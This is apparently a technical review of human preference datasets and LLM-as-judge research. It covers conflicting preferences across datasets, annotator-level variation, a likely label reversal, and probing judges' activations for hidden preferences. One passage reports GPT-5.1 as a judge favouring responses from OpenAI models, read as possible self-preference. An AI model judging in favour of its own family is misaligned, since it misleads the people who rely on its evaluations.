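Their 5% cut-off for rare concepts keeps these estimates reasonably precise. With 10,000 pairs per dataset, 5% is 500 pairs. If the concept has little effect, the standard error of its change in win rate is about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. With a 1% cut-off, it would extend about 20 points either way, more than most of the effects in these datasets.

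### Where the signs flip

Reddit and Chatbot Arena often conflict with the other three datasets:

| Concept | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that emphasises harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

On PRISM, an informal tone had the largest effect of the twelve concepts, and that effect was negative. HH-RLHF's annotators favoured deflecting unethical requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters disliked refusals, so the two datasets conflict on safety.

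Changes of sign are better evidence of a conflict than differences in size. Careless labelling shrinks effects towards zero, and Reddit's filter for clear-cut votes probably enlarges them, but neither would normally reverse their sign. Even a reversal doesn't show that the two groups have different tastes. Reddit users vote on forum comments by other people, while HH-RLHF's annotators judged a chatbot as if they had asked it for help, so the same person could upvote a joke on Reddit and reject it from a chatbot.

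Some preferences are more consistent. Movva and colleagues report that direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predict winning across datasets. The evidence on formatting is more mixed in their full results. Avoiding lists is associated with small increases in win rate on Chatbot Arena (6 points) and PRISM (5 points), although Arena voters favour Markdown overall.

### What happens when developers mix datasets

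Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in the combined data may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, because standard training does not account for disagreement.

Before any adjustment for length, a concept's win rate in a mixture of datasets is the average of its win rates in the separate datasets, weighted by the number of pairs in each that differ on the concept. Suppose one dataset has 10,000 pairs, 20% of which differ in the number of jokes, and the response with more jokes wins 60% of those. Another has 50,000 pairs, only 2% of which differ in the number of jokes, and the response with more jokes wins 40% of those. The smaller dataset contributes 2,000 relevant pairs and the larger one 1,000, so the response with more jokes wins about 53% of the time in the mixture. Weighting by the total size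 of each dataset would incorrectly give about 43%.

A reward model may not learn this average. Its score also depends on the prompt, and forum posts look different from requests to a chatbot, so it could learn to reward jokes in reply to one and penalise them in reply to the other. That would fit both datasets, but the model's behaviour on prompts that resemble neither would be hard to predict. Movva and colleagues didn't train a model on a mixture of the datasets to check this. One test would be to have such a model score joking and serious answers to both kinds of prompt.

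### Giving each annotator a personal slope

A single coefficient can also hide disagreement within a dataset. If half the annotators love bullet points and half hate them, the average effect is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could give annotator a their own slope for feature j:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_{ij} + \gamma x_i), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

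Here β_j is the average slope and τ_j is the standard deviation of individual annotators' slopes around it. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each annotator and pooled the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method medical researchers use to combine trials. Pooling matters because sampling error would make the estimated slopes vary even if everyone had identical tastes. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical standard error of 0.3, the real spread is about √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4.

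The table gives their estimates for selected features. The last column is calculated from the bell curve that the model assumes.

| Feature | Average slope β | Spread τ | Implied share with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose, not an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
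| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Emphasises outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Doesn't discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators differ most on whether they prefer paragraphs or lists, with a spread of 0.42 compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The bell curve implies almost exactly that share, so they probably calculated it from the curve rather than by counting people. If annotators fell into two separate groups, the true share could be quite different.

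The last column is misleading for the final two rows. On food and outdoor activities, 39% of annotators have the opposite sign from the average, but this isn't a real disagreement because nearly all the slopes are tiny, meaning hardly anyone cares about these topics.

The estimates of τ were stable across two pooling methods and two random halves of the annotators. However, this check used only people with at least 200 annotations, who may differ from those who made fewer. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, so someone who often asked for stories could appear to like paragraphs in general.

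Movva and colleagues compare groups instead of individuals by adding an offset δ for each group to the common slope and testing whether it improves the fit. They list 17 significant pairs of a feature and an annotator characteristic. The slope for prose varies with age, education and gender, and the slope for sustainability varies with politics and country. The list gives p-values but not the size or direction of the differences.

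Those p-values are probably too small, because the group regression doesn't include a separate slope for each person. With a spread of 0.42, the average slopes of two groups of 50 people would typically differ by about 0.08 just because of who was in each group. With enough labels per person, this difference would be highly significant in a test that treats every label as independent. Adding personal slopes to the group regression would fix this.

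### What people say they want and what they rate highly

Asking annotators what they like would be simpler, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well their answers match their ratings. It used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 participants first rated how important attributes of AI responses, such as being factual, creative or safe, were to them. Each participant then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 29,347 of these rated responses, all collected in late 2023.

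Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same prompt by the same person. For response j in conversation c, they model the rating s as

$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

The term α_c accounts for everything the responses in a conversation share, including how generous the rater is. The x values are twelve measured features, μ is the effect of the model that wrote the response, and π is the effect of the response's position on the screen.

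Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the word count was associated with 5.56 more rating points (standard error 0.31), although the survey had no question about length. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or AI disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

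The 5.56 points are an association with length, not the effect of adding words. When participants compared two responses from the same model, the association was only 1.84 points. Two responses from one model may differ less in quality, which would weaken any association with length that comes from quality. But these comparisons also came later in the conversations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

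Chen and colleagues related stated priorities to ratings by letting the weight on each attribute depend on how important the participant said it was. The result depended on how they measured the attribute. Their first measures were simple properties of the text, such as figures and names per 100 words for factuality. People who gave an attribute higher priority did not reliably reward these properties more. The average change was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08.

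The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote each response. The average change was 0.93 points. People who said factuality mattered to them tended to favour models that others found factual. When the researchers deliberately paired priorities with the wrong attributes, the average fell to −0.06, so the effect isn't just a tendency to favour good models. But it is small compared with the 5.56 points for length.

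The count of figures and names had almost no association with how factual participants found a response, so it was a poor measure of what they meant by "factual". The first result therefore doesn't show that people lack insight into their own tastes. Interpretable features can fail in the same way. If a feature named "factual" mainly responds to numbers, people who value accuracy may show no preference for it.

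Participants' specific complaints were more informative than their general priorities about how much weight they gave length. In written feedback, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Participants gave length less weight in a conversation if they asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. If the relation is linear, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length roughly zero weight. The association was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. Strangely, requests showed no detectable association with the weight on length in the same conversation. The rules for detecting requests missed about four in five of them, so the size of the association is uncertain.

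Participants differed consistently in how much they valued length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Adjusting for differences in the prompts participants wrote barely changed the spread, so the habits of people who write long prompts don't explain it.

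Identifying that 9% is much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when the researchers estimated each person's slopes separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Adding personal information raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 65.8% by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11 points. Movva and colleagues had more success with a personal slope for paragraphs versus lists, which raised the AUC on Community Alignment by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. They used their most divisive feature, and their annotators had made many more choices.

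### People and model judges on the same pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues also had human choices for the 27,734 pairs that their three model judges labelled. The judges date from late 2025 and newer models have since replaced them, so these findings may not hold for current judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Average agreement with the other two models | Chose the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
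| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

The models agreed with each other more than with people. They may share preferences that people don't have, but people also disagree with one another. Ouyang's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, although on different data, so a model that matches one person's labels 70% of the time may be doing about as well as another person would.

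Claude's preference for the second response is a bigger problem for the analysis. If its verdicts are repeatable, choosing the second response 61.2% of the time means that in at least 22% of pairs it would pick whichever response came second. No concept can affect the verdict in those pairs. Randomising the order stops this position bias from favouring any concept, but the bias still shrinks the estimates. An effect of 20 points in the other pairs would appear as about 16 points overall. Judging every pair in both orders would show which verdicts depend on position.

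The differences in concepts were mostly modest:

- **Refusals.** For fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, Claude's change in win rate was about 4 points lower than people's, while the other two models were closer to people. For fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request, both Claude and GPT-5.1 were about 6 points lower.
- **AI disclaimers.** Claude was the only judge, human or model, to disfavour responses that expressed a personal stance without mentioning an AI's limitations.
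- **Concreteness.** All three models favoured concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty. People leaned the other way.
- **Empathy.** People and models both disfavoured framing a situation as personal growth and resilience rather than in terms of emotions, empathy or spirituality. People disfavoured it less, by at least 7 points.

People disfavoured the growth framing on average, so Wedgwood and colleagues' summary of the last result, that people value personal growth, is too strong. The results for disclaimers and concreteness are easier to interpret, because a judge's position bias can shrink an effect but can't reverse it.

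The human judgements come from three datasets that conflict with one another: Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. An average over all three may not describe any of them. A feature about tradition and flexibility probably occurs mostly in Community Alignment, while fulfilling harmful requests is probably more common in Chatbot Arena. The judgements on these two features could therefore come largely from different people who were given different instructions. Reporting the results separately for each dataset would show whether they do.

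GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues treat this as evidence of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from models like itself. But the model judges agreed with each other on most pairs, so Claude and Gemini may have favoured OpenAI's responses too. If they did, the gap would reflect a preference that model judges share. The paper reports this comparison only for GPT-5.1.

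Safety may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.1 and people. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for that response. This makes sense only if the OpenAI response was the one that refused, because GPT-5.1 favoured fulfilling such requests less than people did. Interpreting the share also requires knowing how often the feature is active in other pairs with an OpenAI response.

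### An agreement rate below chance

Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on 10,418 pairs of comments from two forums, one for legal advice and one for questions about academic life. They report agreement of only about 30% and conclude that large differences in preference are common on these forums.

When choosing between two comments, a judge whose choices were unrelated to what Reddit users like would agree with their votes about 50% of the time, as would any judge if the votes were random. To reach 30%, GPT-5.1 would have to pick the less popular comment 70% of the time, so it would have to identify the more popular comment quite well and consistently choose the other. Chance can't explain this either, because the standard error for that many pairs is about half a percentage point.

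Reversed labels would easily explain it, since they would turn an agreement rate of 70%, which GPT-5.1 achieved on the main dataset, into exactly 30%. This mistake is also easy to make with this data. The card for the original version of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, defines the label as 1 if voters preferred comment A and 0 if they preferred comment B. The newer version, which Wedgwood and colleagues used, keeps this convention. Their own notation numbers the two responses 0 and 1 and sets the label to 1 if response 1 wins. If comment A became response 0, copying the labels unchanged would reverse all of them.

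Sampling is a less likely explanation. It could push agreement this far below 50% only if it favoured pairs on which GPT-5.1 and the voters disagree, and the paper describes no such selection. The original dataset also removes the advantage that early comments often get from being seen by more people, because the preferred comment is never the earlier one. A comment that wins despite arriving later should, if anything, be easier to recognise as better.

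Earlier work on the academic forum also makes opposite tastes hard to believe. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored each factor by taking the number of pairs in which the preferred comment had more of that factor, subtracting the number in which it had less, and dividing by the total number of pairs. In Reddit users' votes, answering the question scored 0.248 and helpful extra information scored 0.193. Without ties, a score of 0.248 would mean that the comment that better answered the question won about 62% of the time, so a judge with the opposite taste would have to favour comments that don't answer the question.

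The concept results are harder to interpret. On the legal forum, Wedgwood and colleagues found that people rated automated replies with links to outside resources highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. It would be surprising if people seeking legal advice preferred a bot's links to an answer about their case, but reversed labels would explain the result. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users somewhat favoured comments without links or exact data, which is consistent with that explanation. But their Reddit results also include a small penalty for not recommending books or resources, and a preference for informal language that fits the labels as Wedgwood and colleagues used them.

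Reversed labels therefore seem the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed this. The dataset includes each comment's vote score, so this is simple to check. If the comment the analysis treats as preferred usually has the lower score, the labels are reversed, and so is every estimate of what Reddit users prefer in that part of the study. Until someone checks, it is safer not to use those estimates.

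### When a difference between two judges is real

A judge's agreement rate doesn't show which concepts influence its choices. Oh and colleagues compared two older models, Mixtral and a version of Tulu 2.5, that each agreed with people on about 52% of summary pairs. Tulu's ranking of factors correlated with people's at 0.51, and Mixtral's at 0.24. However, both models were barely better than guessing, so these rankings rest on weak effects. Among the three models with agreement above 70%, those with higher agreement also had factor rankings closer to people's.

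Comparing coefficients is more informative, provided both judges labelled the same pairs. If one judge saw refusals of harmful requests and the other saw refusals of harmless ones, their coefficients for refusing would differ even if they had identical standards. Both regressions also need the same controls. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their estimates as holding other features constant, but their formula controls only for length. A difference between two judges' coefficients for AI disclaimers could therefore partly reflect a difference in how they treat refusals, since disclaimers and refusals tend to occur together.

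The uncertainty that matters is the uncertainty of the difference. Wedgwood and colleagues give a separate 90% interval for each judge, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. When both judges label the same pairs, an unusual sample tends to move both estimates in the same direction, and subtracting them cancels part of the error. With standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation ρ between the two estimates, the standard error of the difference is

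$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

A researcher can estimate this directly with a bootstrap that refits both judges' regressions on each resample and records the difference.

A rough calculation suggests which of the findings are too large to be explained by sampling error. An average feature in an SAE like theirs is active in one pair in eight, or about 3,500 of the 27,734, so each judge's change in win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If two judges each choose A half the time and agree on 70% of pairs, their choices have a correlation of about 0.4. The difference between people's change in win rate and a model's would then have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

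Claude's 4-point difference on sensitive requests is then about two standard errors from zero. This would usually be significant for a single comparison, but 18 features and three models give 54 comparisons, and two or three of those would look this large by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, a difference needs to exceed about 3.3 standard errors, or a little over 6 points. The 6-point differences on harmful requests are borderline, and the difference of at least 7 points on empathy would remain significant. Rarer features would need larger differences.

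Even a statistically clear difference between two judges' effects for a concept may not be about that concept. A judge that often chooses a response because of its position, or makes more random errors, will have smaller effects for every concept. Plotting one judge's effects against the other's can help check for this. If all of Claude's effects are about a fifth smaller than Gemini's, Claude is probably less consistent. If most of the effects match but the one for AI disclaimers has the opposite sign, the judges probably treat disclaimers differently.

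## Reading preferences from a judge model's activations

A judge model's activations contain more information about two responses than the letter it outputs as its verdict. When the verdict is wrong, the activations may still indicate which response is better. Researchers test for this by training a probe to predict human labels from the activations. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it with open-weight judges but not with GPT-5.1 or Claude.

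These preferences are about which of two given responses is better. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses similar probes to study a different kind of preference, namely which of two tasks a model itself chooses to do.

### From two runs of the judge to a probe

Mukherjee and Sitaram give a recipe that leaves the judge unchanged:

1. Run the judge twice on each pair, once with response A first and once with B first.
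2. Store the activation from every layer at the position just before the verdict.
3. Combine the two runs so that any preference for a position cancels.
4. Fit a small logistic regression to the human labels, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Test it on held-out pairs, and repeat everything with shuffled labels.

To see how the third step works, let s(A,B) measure how strongly the judge favours the first response when A comes first. It has a part c that favours A and a part b that favours the first position, so s(A,B) = b + c and s(B,A) = b − c. Half the difference leaves only c:

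$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(A,B) - s(B,A)\big] = c$$

If b is 1 and c is 0.5, the two measurements are 1.5 and 0.5, so the judge picks the first response both times. Expressed as preferences for A, the measurements are 1.5 and -0.5. Their average is 0.5, which recovers the judge's preference for A even though it is weaker than the preference for the first response. Averaging the raw activation vectors would not recover it, because that average is the same whichever response is called A.

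Mukherjee and Sitaram fit two probes. The lens probe applies the logit lens to each layer and keeps one number per layer, the preference between the two verdicts, so for a judge with 40 layers it has 40 weights and a constant. The residual-stream probe uses the activations, reduced to 48 numbers with PCA. Both probes are fitted by minimising the loss used for a reward model plus λ‖w‖², where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small probe matters because an activation can have 5,000 entries, and a linear classifier on that many entries could fit almost any labelling of 256 pairs perfectly, including a random one. Only accuracy on held-out pairs is informative, and it should be close to 50% if the labels are shuffled.

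*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that writes the verdict into the prompt instead of having the judge model generate it. The prompt ends once with a statement that Choice 1 is better and once with the same statement about Choice 2. The method takes the activation at the final token of each version, subtracts the average activation for that version to remove the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", and uses the difference between the two results as the probe's input. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, a probe trained on labels and one that used the first principal component of the differences both reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.8. Finding that component requires no labels, but one still has to determine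 which end of it means "better".

### Three errors that changed a probe's accuracy

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how badly a test of such a probe can go wrong. Kirin used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model processed the two HH-RLHF conversations in each pair separately, without giving verdicts, and Kirin trained classifiers on its activations to predict which final reply people had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear classifier and 84.5% for a linear probe, but the third version corrects these to 64.7% and 61.5%.

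The nonlinear classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Kirin trained it on replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun of that test, it was right 94.9% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time with the preferred reply second. Testing in only one order also made accuracy seem to peak after the second pass through the data and then collapse to 62.4%. When Kirin combined both orders, accuracy rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%, while the preference for the first position grew and then vanished.

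The linear probe's 84.5% score came from leakage between training and test data. For each pair, the dataset contained the difference Δ between the preferred and rejected activations, labelled positive, and −Δ, labelled negative. A random split often put Δ in one set and −Δ in the other. A probe that classifies one correctly also classifies the other correctly, because w·Δ > 0 implies w·(−Δ) < 0, so the test largely repeated the training data. With the same kind of split, a probe on single replies scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. Splitting the data by pair fixes both problems. Pairs that share a prompt should also stay together.

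Kirin's second version fixed the leak but contained an error that made the reported accuracy too low rather than too high. It kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, although the two conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply. As a result, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs and a score of exactly zero, which was counted as wrong. The probe was right on 61.5% of the other 7,351 pairs, but the reported accuracy was 56.5%. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving ties half credit avoids this.

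The corrected linear result is modest, but reply length alone does not explain it, since always picking the longer reply gives 51.8%. Kirin did not test whether the probe relies on length in subtler ways.

### Why a linear probe cannot show that preference is relational

Kirin's first version also claimed that the model represents preference relationally, as a comparison between two replies rather than a property of each. The evidence was that the linear probe on differences did so much better than the probe on single replies. Apart from the leakage, there is an algebraic problem with this argument. With h_A and h_B for the activations of the two replies, the probe on differences computes

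$$w^\top(h_A - h_B) = w^\top h_A - w^\top h_B$$

The right-hand side scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The probe can't represent a preference that exists only in comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three scores fit this cycle. Its success is therefore not evidence of relational preference. The two linear probes differ only in how Kirin trained them, and they rank pairs almost equally well on the last loop's activations (61.5% and 60.8%).

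Kirin tested the idea with two nonlinear networks, one that scores each reply separately and one that reads both together. The first reached 64.9% and the second 65.6%, with a 95% interval of 0.0 to 1.4 points for the difference. Under the rule Kirin had set in advance for interpreting the result, this left the question unresolved.

The algebra requires a separate activation for each response. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's procedure, the judge reads both responses in one prompt, so a single activation may contain a comparison of the two. A linear probe can't confirm this, because the activation could equally contain a separate score for each response.

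### What the probes recover on LLMBar

LLMBar tests whether judges can recognise which of two responses follows an instruction. Its adversarial pairs make this difficult. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) describes how the developers built one group of these pairs. They found a similar but different instruction, had a stronger model answer it, and paired that answer with a weaker model's answer to the original instruction. As a result, the wrong response is often more polished.

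Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial pairs and averaged their agreement with the human labels:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choose the shorter response | 79.9% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Residual-stream probe | 84.6% |
| Residual-stream probe, nine surface features removed | 68.6% |
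| The same, with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs, so the adversarial pairs did mislead them. Averaging over response orders made the judges slightly worse, which Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute to a position bias that had partly hidden a bias towards longer responses.

The gap between 45.6% and 84.6% greatly overstates what the probe recovers about quality. Always choosing the shorter response, without using the judge, would score 79.9%. Activations encode length, so a probe can learn this rule from the labels. The lens probe does worse than the rule, and the residual-stream probe does better than the rule by less than 5 points.

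The result that controls for surface features is therefore the most important. Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed out length and eight other properties, such as formatting, before fitting the probe. The probe still predicted 68.6% of the labels, about 18 points above the shuffled control. On a subset balanced for length, the probe reached 68.4% and the judge's order-averaged verdict reached 48.2%. This comparison is the fairest because length no longer helps the probe or misleads the judge, and the probe still leads by 20 points.

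All 50 judges beat their shuffled controls, but this is weaker evidence than 50 independent confirmations because every judge saw the same pairs. The main confidence intervals come from resampling judges or model families, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with a different set of pairs.

It's also unclear how much of the signal depends on the judge evaluating the responses, since a similar probe might work on any model that represents the text well. For this reason, Gilg and colleagues trained a baseline probe on text embeddings, and their probes on the model's own activations did better. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't compare their method with a probe on embeddings. Adding one would show whether the 68.6% reflects an evaluation inside the judge or just a good representation of the responses.

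### When the probe helps

To predict where a probe will be useful, Mukherjee and Sitaram train a classifier that knows only the responses' lengths and measure its cross-validated accuracy. It needs labels but no activations. They compared this diagnostic with the probe's gain on eight benchmarks, again averaging over 50 judges:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
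|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
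| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The rank correlation between length-only accuracy and the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict is 0.90, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Across all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, the gain rises by about 5 points for every 10 points of length-only accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts at least 75% of labels, and otherwise using the order-averaged verdict. That verdict is often enough, because averaging over orders provides about two fifths of the lens probe's average gain.

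They take the correlation to show where surface features keep a judge's verdict from reflecting what its activations contain. But a probe that learned only length would also gain most where length predicts the labels. Correlating the diagnostic with the gain after removing surface features would distinguish these explanations. The available figures suggest that length matters a lot. RewardBench 2 has the highest length-only accuracy, yet removing surface features leaves its probe only 8.6 points above the shuffled control, compared with 11 or 18 points on LLMBar, depending on the probe.

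Mukherjee and Sitaram say that RewardBench 2, like LLMBar, was built so that length predicts the label. This is hard to reconcile with Ravuru and Srivastava's search, which found length-related patterns in only three of RewardBench 2's six subsets. Both results could be right, since the patterns in that search concerned single responses rather than pairs, but 96% from length alone is high enough to justify checking how the pairs were constructed.

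The lens probe gains almost nothing on HH-RLHF. It is 1 point better than the one-order verdict, with an interval that includes zero, and 2 points worse than the order-averaged verdict. The activations may still contain more information. Kirin's linear probe reached 61.5% on HH-RLHF after training on 32,000 pairs, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram designed their recipe for small label sets. The larger training set could explain the higher figure, but so could the different model and the different way of reading the text.

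They also tested two sets of answers in Indian languages that judges scored one at a time against a rubric. They predicted that the probe would have no advantage here, because position and relative length can't bias a judge that sees only one answer. The probe had no advantage, but neither method could predict the human scores. The judges' own scores had an average correlation with the human scores of −0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other, and the probe's correlations were 0.017 and −0.053. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge's rubric scores reflect what it represents internally. Each set also had only 80 human scores.

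*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports more encouraging results for single answers. It trains probes on judges' activations to rate one response, and the ratings are more stable and fine-grained than those from ordinary prompting. Mukherjee and Sitaram accept that internal signals can help with single answers when the probabilities a judge gives to different scores are poorly calibrated. Their length diagnostic would not detect this poor calibration.

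### Using a probe in place of the verdict

With 256 labels for each of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, the lens probe agreed with people 68.2% of the time. Agreement was 60.0% with averaging the orders, 58.1% with a majority vote over five sampled verdicts, and 61.7% with telling the judge to ignore length and position. The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 1 to 5 points worse than these alternatives.

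Fine-tuning the judge can work better than probing it. On another set of benchmarks, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 72.4% and the probe 63.4% with the same number of labels. However, the probe beat a full fine-tune of a 24-billion-parameter judge, 75.3% to 65.9%, though Mukherjee and Sitaram used default settings for the fine-tune and don't claim that probes are better in general.

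They also used each method's choices as labels to train a small language model. On LLMBar, the model preferred the right response in 46.3% of test pairs when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. Always choosing the shorter response gives about 80% on LLMBar, so the large gain from the probe's labels could reflect little more than a learned preference for short responses. The test had only 80 pairs.

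A probe trained on one benchmark shouldn't be expected to work on another. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2. A probe trained on other judges beat a new judge's verdict by 8 points on LLMBar, but did worse than the verdict by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 points on RewardBench 2.

Predictors may transfer more easily to new benchmarks when their targets are narrower. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. They then used a judge model's activations to predict whether it would lower its score. On three benchmarks excluded from training, a linear predictor had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that was given only the text.

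### Decoding a preference and changing a verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe results support the claim that human preferences can be decoded from a judge's activations. Their claim that activations influence the verdict rests on separate experiments with 41 of the judges.

In one experiment, the researchers ran the judge model on the same pair in both orders and copied the activation just before the verdict from one run into the other. They did this at ten depths and recorded the earliest at which the verdict flipped for most pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the network, whereas the logit lens could not recover the final verdict until 91%. This suggests that the middle layers contain information that can determine the verdict, but in a form the logit lens can't decode.

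Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found evidence that a judgement forms before the model puts it into words. They traced the connections that affect the output when a model rates a text from 1 to 5, and again when it gives a label such as yes or no. Both formats used a shared part of the network, which fed separate components for each format. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating signal. In one exception, Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench, recovery stayed near zero. RewardBench was the only task about preferences between responses.

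Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations to remove particular biases. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. To remove length, they found the direction u that predicts it and subtracted each activation's component along that direction. For a single direction of length 1, this is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

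Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with people did not change. If length had been outweighing a quality signal that also fed into the verdict, removing length should have improved agreement on pairs where length had misled the judge. The result suggests that the signal the probe finds has little effect on the verdict, although a more specific test would be needed to establish that.

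How researchers choose the components to edit also matters. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, estimates each component's direct contribution to the output. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking obtained by removing them. The shortcut leaves out indirect effects, which pass through later parts of the network and made up about 82% of the biased effect.

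Xu and colleagues reproduced the biased scores on clean answers by adding a bias direction to the judge's activations. Subtracting the direction from the activations on biased answers brought the scores back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, not that the judge normally relies on it.

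### Whether the judge used the information

Even if a probe can decode a preference from a judge's activation and intervening on that activation changes the verdict, the judge may not have used that preference to reach its verdict. The probe and the intervention may involve different information in the same activation. Across 39 of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, the depth at which copying an activation first flipped the verdict was almost uncorrelated with the probe's gain (correlation 0.06).

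Maiya and colleagues tested more directly whether judge models use the direction a probe finds. They removed their probe's direction from the last token's activation at every layer and asked the model to judge again. If the verdict had depended on that direction, accuracy should have dropped. For five models and both kinds of probe, the F1 score changed by −0.01 to +0.03. They take this as evidence that the judges don't use these features.

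The test isn't conclusive. Several directions may carry the same information, so removing one may leave the others available. SparseRM's good results with random directions make this plausible. The probe also read activations at a token that already gave a verdict, whereas the model produces its own verdict at the previous position. As Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have found the model's assessment of a statement it had just read, which may not be what the model uses to choose.

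A judge that uses the information can still give a wrong verdict if length or position outweighs it. Removing a bias can help in this case but not when the judge never uses the information, so anyone who wants to repair a judge needs to distinguish the two cases. When the probe is right and the verdict is wrong, the probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

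## Testing whether a concept changes the judgement

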